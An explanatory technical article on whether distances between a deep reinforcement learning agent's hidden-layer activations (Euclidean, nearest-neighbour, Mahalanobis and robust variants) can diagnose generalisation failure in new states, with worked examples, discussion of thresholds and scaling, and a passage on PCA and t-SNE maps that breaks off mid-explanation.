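# Distance in learned representations as a diagnostic of generalisation failure in deep reinforcement learning

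## Reinforcement learning agents, their internal activations and the ways they fail in new states

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, and the environment returns a numerical reward after each action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers chooses the actions.

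Deep reinforcement learning agents have reached superhuman scores on every Atari 2600 game in the field's most common benchmark, but small changes to a game can sharply lower their scores. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, overwrote values in the memory of Atari games, mostly to make the games easier. In one variant, a chicken must cross a road on which the cars stand still. People who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes scored higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. The neural-network agents mostly got worse, and even the most robust, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

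One proposal for predicting where such an agent will fail is to examine the network's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way from picture to action. A researcher can measure how far the activations for a new situation lie from those for the training situations. A large distance may mean that the agent is about to do badly. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) reported such a link in the Atari game Amidar. It is hard to establish whether the link holds in general, because a situation that is unfamiliar to the network does not always change the agent's behaviour, and a change in behaviour does not always reduce the reward.

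### A small game and its vocabulary

A toy grid game from the same paper illustrates the terms. The agent starts every episode in the same cell and has three actions: right, right-and-up, and right-and-down. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal cell and nothing elsewhere. A wall blocks part of the grid.

The state is the full situation, which here means the agent's cell and the positions of the wall and the goal. The observation is what the agent receives, such as a picture of the grid. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers often assume the observation reveals the whole state. A picture of this grid does, but a single frame of a ball in flight doesn't show the ball's direction, so Atari agents receive the last four frames at once.

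A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. The return is the total reward that the agent collects from a state onward. Usually every step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and the goal three moves away, the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. If moving right is the first of three moves to the goal, its Q-value is 0.81. Moving right-and-down has a Q-value of 0 if it takes the agent behind the wall, where it can no longer reach the goal. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the largest Q-value at every step.

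### How a network gets from pixels to an action

A table with one Q-value per state and action works for a grid this small, but not for Atari images. The usual input is four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and in a varied game the agent will hardly ever see exactly the same input twice. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q-values from the pixels.

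*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) sets out the standard design. Three convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image, come first: 32 filters of 8 by 8, then 64 of 4 by 4, then 64 of 3 by 3. Their output, 3,136 numbers, feeds a layer of 512 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. These 512 units are the last hidden layer. (The original network, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), had 256.) The output layer then computes one more weighted sum per action. If φ(s) stands for the 512 activations, the estimated Q-value is

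Q̂(s, a) = w_a · φ(s) + b_a

where the weights w_a and the constant b_a belong to action a. The agent takes the action with the largest estimate, apart from occasional random moves for the sake of exploration, as the code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out.

A policy network outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of Q-values. The layers before its output layer can be the same as a Q-network's. When actions are discrete, the output layer produces a score for each action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines softmax as raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the network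 outputs a distribution over the range of possible values.

"What is the representation in a deep RL agent?" ask Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They cut the network in two: the early layers produce φ, and the late layers estimate values from it. In the same spirit, a representation is the vector of activations that a chosen layer produces for a given observation. The last hidden layer is a natural choice because whatever the output layer uses about the observation has to pass through it. Two observations with identical representations get identical Q-values and so the same action. For a linear output layer, a bound covers near-identical ones as well:

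|Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s′, a)| ≤ ‖w_a‖ · ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

When the representations of two states are a small distance apart, the network's Q-value estimates for those states must be similar. This bound applies only to the estimates, and the states' true Q-values can still be far apart.

The measured distance depends on which layer, and even which network, the activations come from. Many agents train a policy network (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic), with or without shared early layers. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) separated the two networks in agents that played games with generated levels. The actor's representation carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared representation did, and the critic's carried 35% more. A distance measured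 in the critic could well increase sharply at a new level while the same distance in the actor hardly changes.

### Training states and test states

In supervised learning, such as image classification, a researcher trains on one part of a fixed collection of examples and tests on the rest. Reinforcement learning has no fixed collection, because the agent's own behaviour produces its data. An agent that learns early to go up rarely sees the lower half of the grid again. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives this changing distribution of samples as the reason results from supervised learning do not carry over directly. A researcher could still withhold some recorded states from the learning steps, but Witty and colleagues object that such a test ignores exploration, because an agent that has only seen a narrow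 strip of the game can pass it when the held-out states come from the same strip.

One remedy is to train agents on some versions of an environment and test them on others. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simulator is a fixed program whose only noise comes from its random seed, so they use different seeds for training and testing. About 10 training seeds were enough to avoid overfitting in Acrobot, a simple control task, but agents overfitted even with 100 in a throwing task with five possible target boxes. Other benchmarks split by level. In Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, the standard protocol is to train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range.

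Witty and colleagues disregard the training record altogether and sort states by how an agent could get there:

- On-policy states are those that the trained agent visits by itself from the normal start, with a probability above some small threshold. In the grid game they are the cells along its habitual route.
- Off-policy states are those that some other behaviour would reach from the same start but this agent does not, such as the cells along the routes it never takes.
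- Unreachable states are valid states that no behaviour could reach from the start. Every move in the grid game goes right, so the upper left corner is unreachable, although an agent placed there could still walk to the goal.

A state is "valid" if the rules of the game determine what happens next, which excludes screens of random pixels. The paper uses the example of a lookup table to argue that unreachable states matter. With enough exploration, an agent using a table could learn the right value for every reachable state and so perform perfectly both on-policy and off-policy. Few people would say that this agent generalises, since it has only stored the answers, but only a test on unreachable states would reveal the failure.

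The term "off-policy" also describes learning methods that can learn from actions another policy chose, and a deep Q-network is off-policy in that sense whatever states it is tested on. The partition of states depends on what the finished agent does, so only unreachable states are guaranteed to be new. An off-policy state may well have turned up during training, when the agent was still exploring, and may even be in the reference set, the collection of training states that a researcher compares new states with.

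A state that is new to the agent is not necessarily hard. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) built a cross-shaped grid with the goal at the centre and four training levels, each with its own starting arm and background colour. Along the best routes, the background colour alone is enough to identify the right action. The test level has a white background, so none of its states can be reached during training. An agent that trains only on the best routes can learn to choose actions by colour, which doesn't help on a white background. Training on every reachable state removes the correlation between colour and action, and the agent then has much less trouble with the white level.

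The usual measure of how much an agent loses in new conditions is the generalisation gap. For a policy π, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

GenGap(π) = average return in training conditions − average return in test conditions

An agent that averages 0.8 in training and 0.3 in testing has a generalisation gap of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues warn against judging an agent by this gap alone. A random policy is likely to have a gap of 0 because it performs equally badly in training and testing. The test conditions may also be harder or easier than the training conditions, in which case part of the gap comes from that difference in difficulty.

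### Three versions of the hypothesis

For a fixed trained agent, layer and reference set, the representation distance d(s) of a new state s is how far φ(s) lies from the representations of the reference set. The diagnostic hypothesis is that the larger d(s) is, the further the agent's return falls below what a good agent would collect from the same state. The comparison with a good agent is needed because a low return is not always a failure of generalisation. For example, every agent gets 0 from a state where the goal is already out of reach.

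Researchers test at least three different claims under this description. The strongest is that, within one agent's experience, the agent does badly in the states with large distances. An alarm on a working robot needs this version. A weaker claim is that test conditions (a moved wall, a new starting cell) with larger distances, averaged over many states, have lower returns. The Amidar finding is of this type, and so is the theory of Lyu and colleagues, which relates the generalisation gap to the distance between representations with and without visual distractions. A third claim is that, among several trained networks, the one whose representations shift most between training and test generalises worst.

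Evidence for one version of the claim is weak evidence for the others. Suppose that moving the goal gives an average distance of 8 and a large loss of performance, while repainting the wall gives an average distance of 2 and hardly any loss. The distances rank the two conditions correctly, but among the states with a moved goal, the worst failures might still have the smallest distances. An alarm triggered by large distances would then go off at the wrong moments.

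Distances need some normalisation before they can be compared between agents, because their scale can change without affecting behaviour. If every activation in the last hidden layer is multiplied by ten and the output weights are divided by ten, the Q-values and actions stay the same but all distances grow tenfold. When Wang and colleagues compared 150 representations from a maze game, one of their measures divided each distance by the largest in the same network. They also studied a different outcome, which was how well a frozen representation served an agent that went on to learn a new task.

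Even in a single state, a large distance does not always lead to lost reward. The activations can move a long way without changing which Q-value is largest, in which case the agent takes the same action. The action can also change without reducing the reward. In the grid game, every move goes right, so all successful routes from a given cell take the same number of moves, and an agent that switches from an upper route to a lower one loses no reward.

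### Unfamiliar states and conflated states

A network can mishandle a new state by placing it far from everything in the reference set, so that the output layer applies its weights to activations unlike any it was trained on. Witty and colleagues interpret their worst Amidar cases this way and write that the agent does not "recognize" those states. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides such shifts into two kinds. Some stay within the main directions along which training activations already varied, which suggests that the output layers are having to extrapolate. When the shift is in new directions, the problem is more likely in the layers that produce the representation.

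The opposite failure is conflation, in which the network gives the new state nearly the same representation as a familiar state that requires a different action. If the goal was in the same cell throughout training, the network never had to represent its location, so moving the goal up a row may barely change the representation. The agent then follows its old route, misses the goal, and gets 0 when it could have got 0.81, even though the distance between the two states' representations is close to zero.

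Something like this may happen in Pong, where Blüml and colleagues describe earlier evidence that agents infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. Performance drops when the opponent is hidden or moves differently. A network that tracked only the paddle would conflate states that differ in the ball's position. But scores alone can't show whether this causes the drop, since a motionless opponent might equally well produce activations unlike any in training.

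A good policy network should merge many states. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an inspector on an assembly line who can only accept or reject each part. The most compressed representation that still allows perfect play has two points, one for each action. If a network with only those two points wrongly accepts a defective part, the episode ends early under the rules, but the part is mapped to the "accept" point and its distance to the reference set is zero. In this extreme case, distance can't be used to detect any of the network's mistakes.

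Distance from the reference set can therefore directly reveal only unfamiliarity. To find conflation, a researcher has to know from some other source that two states need different actions or have different values, and then check whether their representations are too close together. The network's own value estimates are a poor source. Wang and colleagues compare distances between representations with distances between estimated values, but the network computes those values from the same activations, so it will also assign the same value to two states that it merges. To establish that the states differ, the researcher needs returns from actual play or someone who knows the rules of the game.

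## How distance between activations is measured

A representation distance depends on four choices: the layer the activations come from, the training states in the reference set, the metric, and whether the final number is for one state, a pair of states or a whole set of conditions. Different choices can reverse which of two states appears less familiar to the same agent.

### The layer and the reference set

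The formulas below work on any layer, and the last hidden layer is the usual choice. A researcher must also decide whether to record its units before or after the step that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is −1 in a training state and −50 in a new state. Before that step, the two values differ by 49. Afterwards, the output layer receives 0 from this unit in both states, so the difference can't affect the action.

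Some metrics need a covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of units varies together, and this is a problem in earlier layers because they are larger. In the standard Atari network, the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries for the 512 units of the last hidden layer and 4.9 million for the 3,136 outputs of the convolutional layers.

The activations can also come from a separate network. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, trained an agent to set 22 magnets in a simulated particle accelerator. They measured distance in a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each beam profile from 16,000 numbers to three and then rebuild it. A large distance in those three numbers indicates an unusual beam, but the distance does not depend on how the agent's own network processes that beam.

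A researcher builds the reference set by running a collection of training states through the finished network. Activations saved during training can't be used, because the weights have changed since. If the collection contains only states from the finished agent's own play, every off-policy state is likely to look unfamiliar. Adding states from early exploration fixes that, but the agent will never have learned to handle some of them, and these will have small distances however badly it plays there. Saxena and Scheinker trained their autoencoder on 680,000 beam profiles generated by randomly perturbing an expert's magnet settings, not on profiles from the agent's training episodes. A profile could therefore resemble the autoencoder's training data but not the agent's, or the reverse.

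### Euclidean distance and nearest neighbours

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. For two representations x and y with p units each,

d(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_p − y_p)²]

The simplest score for a new state is its Euclidean distance from the mean of the reference set. This works badly if the training representations don't form a single compact cluster. If they form a ring, a point at the centre has a distance of zero from the mean, although no training state was near it.

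Measuring the distance to nearby training points avoids this. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, developed the standard version for image classifiers. They divide each activation vector by its length, z = φ(s)/‖φ(s)‖, and score a new input by

r_k(s) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest vector in the reference set. With k = 1, a single odd training state can make a whole region look familiar. A large k has the opposite drawback: if a bonus level accounts for only 30 reference states and k is 50, the fiftieth neighbour of every bonus-level state lies somewhere else, and the whole level looks unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues settled on k = 50 for 50,000 images in ten classes and k = 200 for a hundred classes.

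They also found that the method worked poorly on the unnormalised activations of a standard classifier. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so (1, 1) and (10, 10) become the same point. If no activation is negative, the largest possible distance between two normalised vectors is √2, or about 1.41.

The alarm threshold comes from the reference set. The method in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) is to compute each reference point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and sort the distances. With 10,000 points and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance.

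Reinforcement learning data differ from collections of unrelated images because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical. A reference frame's nearest neighbours are therefore often the frames just before and after it. Frames from a new episode have no such near-duplicates in the reference set, so they tend to exceed the threshold even under training conditions, unless the researcher ignores neighbours from the same episode or sets the threshold on held-out episodes.

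### Mahalanobis distance and its threshold

Euclidean distance gives a deviation the same weight in every direction, including directions in which the training activations hardly vary. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If μ is the mean of the reference representations and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

D²(s) = (φ(s) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(s) − μ)

The principal components of the training activations make this easier to read. They are perpendicular directions, and the first is the direction in which the activations vary most, the second the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. If cᵢ is the new state's deviation from the mean along component i, and λᵢ is the training variance there, then

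D²(s) = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + … + c_p²/λ_p

Each deviation counts in units of the standard deviation in its own direction.

For example, a layer might have two units whose activations can be positive or negative. Over the reference set, these activations are uncorrelated, with mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. Point A is at (2, 0) and point B is at (0, 1).

| Point | Euclidean distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
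|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 2 | (2/2)² = 1 |
| B = (0, 1) | 1 | (1/0.2)² = 25 |

A is twice as far from the mean as B in Euclidean distance, but it is only one standard deviation away because training states vary a lot in that direction. B is five standard deviations away, so the two metrics rank the points in opposite order.

The usual alarm threshold is set by assuming that the training activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to p dimensions. D² is then the sum of p squared independent standard normal variables, so it has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. For p = 2, 95% of this distribution lies below 5.99, so an alarm at 5.99 should go off for 5% of ordinary training states. A, with D² = 1, is unremarkable, since about 61% of training states lie further out. B triggers the alarm, and only about four in a million training states would lie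 further out.

Real data often don't match the chi-squared curve. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, warn that a chi-squared cutoff often flags too many points. In the accelerator study, Saxena and Scheinker model their training beams as a standard Gaussian in three dimensions, for which the 95% threshold is 7.81 for D² or 2.80 for D. Ordinary beams mostly had Mahalanobis values of roughly 2 to 4, and beams from a badly displaced magnet about 5 to 6. If those values are squared distances, the chi-squared threshold would miss the displaced magnet, and if they aren't, it would flag many ordinary beams. Saxena and Scheinker instead choose the threshold from the training distances and describe it as a calibration parameter.

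### One Gaussian per action

A single Gaussian is a poor description of activations that form several clusters. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fit one Gaussian for each action. The training states divide into groups by action, and each group has its own mean μ_a and covariance matrix Σ_a. The score of a new state is its squared distance to the closest group:

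M(s) = min over a of (φ(s) − μ_a)ᵀ Σ_a⁻¹ (φ(s) − μ_a)

The method flags a state if M(s) exceeds the chi-squared threshold. This is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the state belongs to one of the training groups.

Taking the minimum makes the test conservative. If an ordinary state belongs to the group for moving right, its distance to that group exceeds the 95% threshold with a probability of 5%. M(s) can't be larger than that distance, but it is smaller if another group is closer, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

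To see the size of the effect in one dimension, suppose the activations for moving right have mean 0, those for moving up have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With only the right-moving group, the alarm goes off below −1.96 and above 1.96. With both groups, it goes off below −1.96 and above 3.96, and the false-alarm rate for right-moving states drops from 5% to 2.5%. However, abnormal states between 1.96 and 3.96 no longer set off the alarm.

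Image classifiers need the minimum distance because the correct class of a new image is unknown. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action doesn't have this problem if states are grouped by the action it chose. A researcher can compare a new state with just the group for the action the agent chose there, which restores the 5% rate under the Gaussian assumption. Agents with continuous actions have no ready-made groups.

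Many image-classification detectors give every class the same covariance matrix, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the assumption of a shared covariance implausible. They conclude that the Mahalanobis distance nevertheless works well because it uses information that isn't useful for classification. If the same holds for agents, a large Mahalanobis distance may often reflect activity that has little influence on the choice of action.

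A related score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, is the distance to the closest group minus D²(s) computed with one Gaussian for all the training data. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes it as an earlier attempt to improve detection of inputs that differ only slightly from the training data.

### The robust version

Unusual states in the reference set can make one another harder to detect. They shift the mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance, which makes their own distances small. Statisticians call this masking. Hubert and colleagues demonstrate it with the amounts of two constituents in 59 Italian wines, where ordinary Mahalanobis distance reveals three mild outliers and the robust version reveals eight.

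The robust version estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed part of the data. The researcher chooses a number h between half of the n observations and all of them. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is the set of h observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, a measure of the volume the points occupy. If μ_MCD is their mean and Σ_MCD their covariance matrix after a correction c₀, the robust squared distance is

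RD²(s) = (φ(s) − μ_MCD)ᵀ Σ_MCD⁻¹ (φ(s) − μ_MCD)

There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 30 wines out of 59, too many to check. The usual algorithm starts from a few random points, computes each wine's distance from them, keeps the h closest, and repeats with the mean and covariance of those h. The determinant never increases between rounds. The algorithm can stop at a poor solution, so it runs from many starting points and keeps the best result.

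The correction c₀ is needed because the tightest half of a Gaussian cloud is much less spread out than the whole. In two dimensions, with h = n/2, c₀ is about 3.26. Without it, every squared distance would be about 3.26 times too large, and the 5.99 threshold would flag about 40% of ordinary points instead of 5%.

Zhang and colleagues combine robust distances with a separate Gaussian for each action. This makes sense if the reference set contains sensor glitches or corrupted frames. In a clean simulator, however, the unusual training states may be rare parts of the game. If 10% of the states in which the agent moves right come from an underwater level, the robust fit may leave all of them out and then flag them. The robust distance is measured from the majority of the training states, even though the agent trained on the minority too.

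### Activations that aren't Gaussian

Activations that are cut off at zero fit a Gaussian poorly. For example, the weighted sum of a unit that usually outputs zero might be Gaussian with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, so that it is positive in only 2.3% of training states. After the cut, the unit's activations have a mean of 0.008 and a standard deviation of 0.075. An activation of 0.5 is then 6.5 standard deviations from the mean and adds 42 to D². A Gaussian would produce a deviation that large less than once in ten billion states, but this unit exceeds 0.5 in about six training states per thousand. A layer of several hundred units may contain many like it.

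A unit that is inactive in every training state is even harder to handle. Its variance is zero, so Σ has no inverse. One workaround, the pseudo-inverse, drops directions without variance, so the unit adds nothing to the distance even if a new state activates it. Another workaround adds a small constant ε to every variance. With ε = 0.001, an activation of 0.5 in this unit adds 250 to the squared distance. The choice of workaround can therefore determine whether a clear sign of an unfamiliar state is ignored or dominates the score.

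Activations may not be Gaussian even when the layer doesn't cut them off at zero. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* examined a 256-unit layer without this cut and found that even the leading principal components were clearly skewed or flat-topped. In image classifiers, Sun and colleagues formally tested the activations of each class for normality and rejected normality every time.

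Müller and Hein found that the lengths of activation vectors in several image classifiers varied far more than they would under a Gaussian in many dimensions, where all the lengths should be similar. Long vectors got large Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image was unusual, while plain black images produced short vectors and were often mistaken for familiar ones. Müller and Hein therefore divided each vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians, which consistently improved detection across 44 models.

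For a Q-network, this remedy discards the length of φ(s), which affects how much reward the network predicts. Doubling φ(s) doubles the w_a · φ(s) part of every Q-value. If the constants b_a are about equal, the same action still has the largest Q-value, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

A researcher can also drop the Gaussian assumption and keep the score. Zhang and colleagues' distribution-free version uses conformal inference, which ranks a new state's score among those of held-out training states. If m is the number of held-out states, the p-value is

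p = (1 + number of held-out states with a score at least as large) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 held-out states score at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100, and an alarm set at 5% goes off. The false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any distribution, as long as an ordinary new state is interchangeable with the held-out ones. Successive frames from one episode aren't interchangeable with frames from another, so it is safer to hold out and compare whole episodes.

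### Many dimensions and too few states

Squared Mahalanobis distances grow with the number of units. In a Gaussian with 512 dimensions, ordinary states have an average D² of 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and the 95% threshold is about 566. If point B were in such a layer, five standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in the rest, its expected D² would be about 535, so it would probably not be flagged. In two dimensions the same deviation gave a D² of 25, well above the threshold of 5.99, but here the normal variation in the other 510 dimensions hides it.

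Euclidean distances have a similar problem. Two random points from a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian are about 32 apart, give or take 1, so a point's nearest neighbour is barely closer than the rest. The problem is often milder in trained networks because their activations vary mainly in a few directions. In the platform game from *Latent Space Perturbations*, one of the 256 principal components accounted for about 60% of the training variance, and the top ten accounted for more than 88%.

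The remaining components can distort a Mahalanobis distance. Some had training variances around 10⁻¹³. Because D² divides each squared deviation by the training variance, a deviation of just 0.00001 in one of these components adds 1,000 to D², when the 95% threshold for all 256 dimensions together is about 294. For the same reason, *Latent Space Perturbations* disregards huge ratios between test and training variance in these directions.

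Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data even if no variance is close to zero. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five observations per dimension for the MCD, which means more than 1,280 states for a 256-unit layer. A Procgen agent chooses among 15 actions, so fitting a separate Gaussian for each action would take more than 19,200 states even if the agent used every action equally often. Collecting enough states for rare actions would take far longer recordings.

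Five per dimension is also too few for a chi-squared threshold. With 1,280 independent Gaussian states and 256 dimensions, the estimated Σ fits the chance pattern of those particular states. Their own average D² comes out at 256, as it should, but the expected value for a new state from the same distribution is

256 × (1 + 1/1,280) × 1,279/1,022 ≈ 321

This is above the threshold of 294, so the threshold would flag roughly four in five ordinary new states. Hubert and colleagues note that an F-distribution, which allows for the sample size, is a better approximation when data are scarce. Setting the threshold from held-out states also avoids the problem. Sun and colleagues see an advantage in nearest neighbours because the method needs no inverse covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable.

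Dimension reduction is the other common response. A researcher keeps the top few principal components and computes D² in those alone, which removes the tiny variances and reduces the data required. It can also remove the anomaly. If we keep only the first component in the two-unit example, A still scores 1, but B drops from 25 to 0 because it deviates only along the discarded component.

### Pairs of states and whole conditions

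All the scores so far apply to one new state at a time. When a researcher changes only how the environment looks, a more direct comparison is available. Lyu and colleagues write f for a visual distraction, which may change colours, the background or the camera position but not the physical structure of the agent. For a state s, the paired representation deviation is ‖φ(s) − φ(f(s))‖, the distance between the representations of the original picture and the altered one. A common average over a trajectory of T + 1 states uses squared distances:

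PRD² = [‖φ(s₀) − φ(f(s₀))‖² + … + ‖φ(s_T) − φ(f(s_T))‖²] / (T + 1)

This comparison needs two renderings of the same moment but no reference set. Producing both renderings is easy in a simulator and rarely possible on a real robot. The comparison also makes no sense when a goal or wall has moved, because the underlying state is then different.

The simplest way to compare whole conditions is to measure the distance between their average representations. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) averages each test environment's representations over ten trajectories and takes the Euclidean distance to the training average. This distance misses shifts that cancel out, such as when half the states move by +5 along one axis and the other half by −5. It also reflects changes in both appearance and behaviour, without separating them. An agent that gets stuck in a corner under a new background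 will produce a different average partly because it spends its time there.

*Latent Space Perturbations* describes shifts between conditions in more detail, component by component. Let mᵢ and λᵢ be the mean and variance of the training representations along the i-th principal component of the training data, and mᵢ′ and λᵢ′ the mean and variance of the test representations along that same direction. The sizes of the two kinds of shift are

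mean shift: E_μ = (m₁′ − m₁)² + … + (m_p′ − m_p)²

variance shift: E_λ = (λ₁′ − λ₁)² + … + (λ_p′ − λ_p)²

The share of E_μ in the top ten components indicates whether the shift follows the directions in which training states already differed. For new backgrounds in the platform game, this share was 87.5%. About a quarter of the total discrepancy in the leading components came from changes in the distribution's shape that mean and variance don't capture.

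One reason to be careful with the 87.5% is that E_μ uses raw units, so high-variance directions can easily dominate it. In the two-unit example, shifting the mean by (2, 1) gives E_μ = 5, and the first component accounts for 80% of that. Measured in standard deviations, however, the shift is five times larger in the second component.

The other reason is the design of the comparison. The training representations came from many game states with one appearance, while the test representations came from a single game state with many appearances. Even if the background had stayed the same, the test average would have been the representation of that one state, which usually differs from the average over all states. The difference would tend to lie along the leading components, because states differ most along them. Part of the shift may therefore come from the choice of state, although the paper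 attributes all of it to the backgrounds. Comparing the altered pictures with the original picture of the same state would show how much of the shift the backgrounds cause.

### Comparing distances between networks

As noted earlier, distances in the last hidden layer can grow tenfold without any change in behaviour. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and its constant by 10 makes it ten times as active, because max(0, 10u) = 10 × max(0, u), and output weights a tenth the size cancel the factor:

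(w_a/10) · (10φ(s)) + b_a = w_a · φ(s) + b_a

An average Euclidean distance of 8 in one network and 80 in another could therefore describe two agents that behave identically.

The same operation works on a single unit. If we multiply only the second unit of the two-unit example by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, A stays at (2, 0) and B moves to (0, 10). B is now further out than A in Euclidean distance, reversing their order, but the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A Euclidean ranking of states therefore depends on how the units are scaled, even within one network.

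Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this weakness. Robust versions stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, as Hubert and colleagues note, and so does the ordinary version, because the change in Σ cancels the change in the activations. Adding a fixed ε to the variances, as Saxena and Scheinker do for numerical stability, breaks this invariance. With ε = 0.01, B's score is 1/(0.04 + 0.01) = 20. If the layer's activations shrink by a factor of 10, the score falls to 0.01/(0.0004 + 0.01), or about 0.96, well under the threshold.

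| Measure | Whole layer × 10 | One unit × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance or paired deviation | × 10 | can change rankings |
| Nearest-neighbour distance after division by length | unchanged | can change rankings |
| Mahalanobis distance | unchanged | unchanged |
| Mahalanobis distance with a fixed ε | changes | can change rankings |
| Mean shift E_μ | × 100 | can change rankings |
| Variance shift E_λ | × 10,000 | can change rankings |

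Training doesn't set these scales at random, so two networks with the same design and settings may well end up with similar ones, but this isn't guaranteed. Differences in scale are most likely to distort comparisons between training methods. If one method produces activations a tenth the size of another's, its paired representation deviation under a new background will also be a tenth as large, without any gain in robustness.

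Dividing each distance by a typical distance between two training states in the same network corrects for the overall scale of the activations, but not for differences in scale between units. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. However, it gives equal weight to a deviation of one standard deviation in every direction, including directions that don't affect the policy's output. Typical values of the squared distance, D², also vary with the number of units, so a researcher comparing networks of different sizes should convert each value into a percentile among held-out training states from the same network.

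## What maps of activation space show

A distance score ranks states by how unfamiliar they are, but it doesn't show what the unfamiliar states have in common. To look for shared features, researchers often draw a map, a scatter plot with one point per state, in which states with similar representations should lie close together. Two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between vectors of 512 activations, so every map distorts some of them, and which ones it distorts depends on the method.

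### How PCA and t-SNE flatten activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) plots each state's deviations along the first two principal components and drops the rest. For any two states,

(distance between activations)² = (distance on the map)² + (distance in the dropped components)²

A PCA map can show two states as closer together than they are, but never as farther apart, because it drops some components. Two states that are 3 apart on the map and 4 apart in the dropped components are 5 apart in the full activation space. The map preserves large distances best, because the first components are the directions in which the plotted states vary most. Once a researcher has computed the components, the same formula gives every new state a place on the map.

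The other common method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), preserves neighbours instead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps:

1. For each state i, convert its distances d_ij to the other states into probabilities that add up to 1: p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij²/2σ_i²) / (the sum of exp(−d_ik²/2σ_i²) over all other states k).
2. Choose the width σ_i separately for each state, so that its probabilities have a preset perplexity.
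3. Combine the two directions into one number per pair, p_ij = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n, where n is the number of states.
4. Put the states on a flat map and compute similarities there with a different curve: q_ij is proportional to 1/(1 + D_ij²), where D_ij is the distance on the map, and all the q_ij add up to 1.
5. Move the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of numbers, the sum of p_ij × log(p_ij/q_ij) over all pairs.

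Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of a state's neighbour probabilities. *How t-SNE works*, from the documentation of the openTSNE software package, describes it as a continuous version of the number of nearest neighbours. If a state has 30 equally probable neighbours and no others, its perplexity is 30.

Suppose a state has three others at distances 1, 2 and 5, and σ is 1. Their probabilities are 0.82, 0.18 and about five in a million, which gives a perplexity of 1.6. Moving the farthest state from 5 to 50 barely changes these numbers. The mismatch in step 5 is also asymmetric. Two neighbours that the map has separated, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, add 0.046 to the sum. The opposite error, with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, contributes only −0.0005 through its own term, and increases the sum only because it leaves less similarity for other pairs. t-SNE therefore preserves information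 about which states are neighbours, and much less about how far away the others are.

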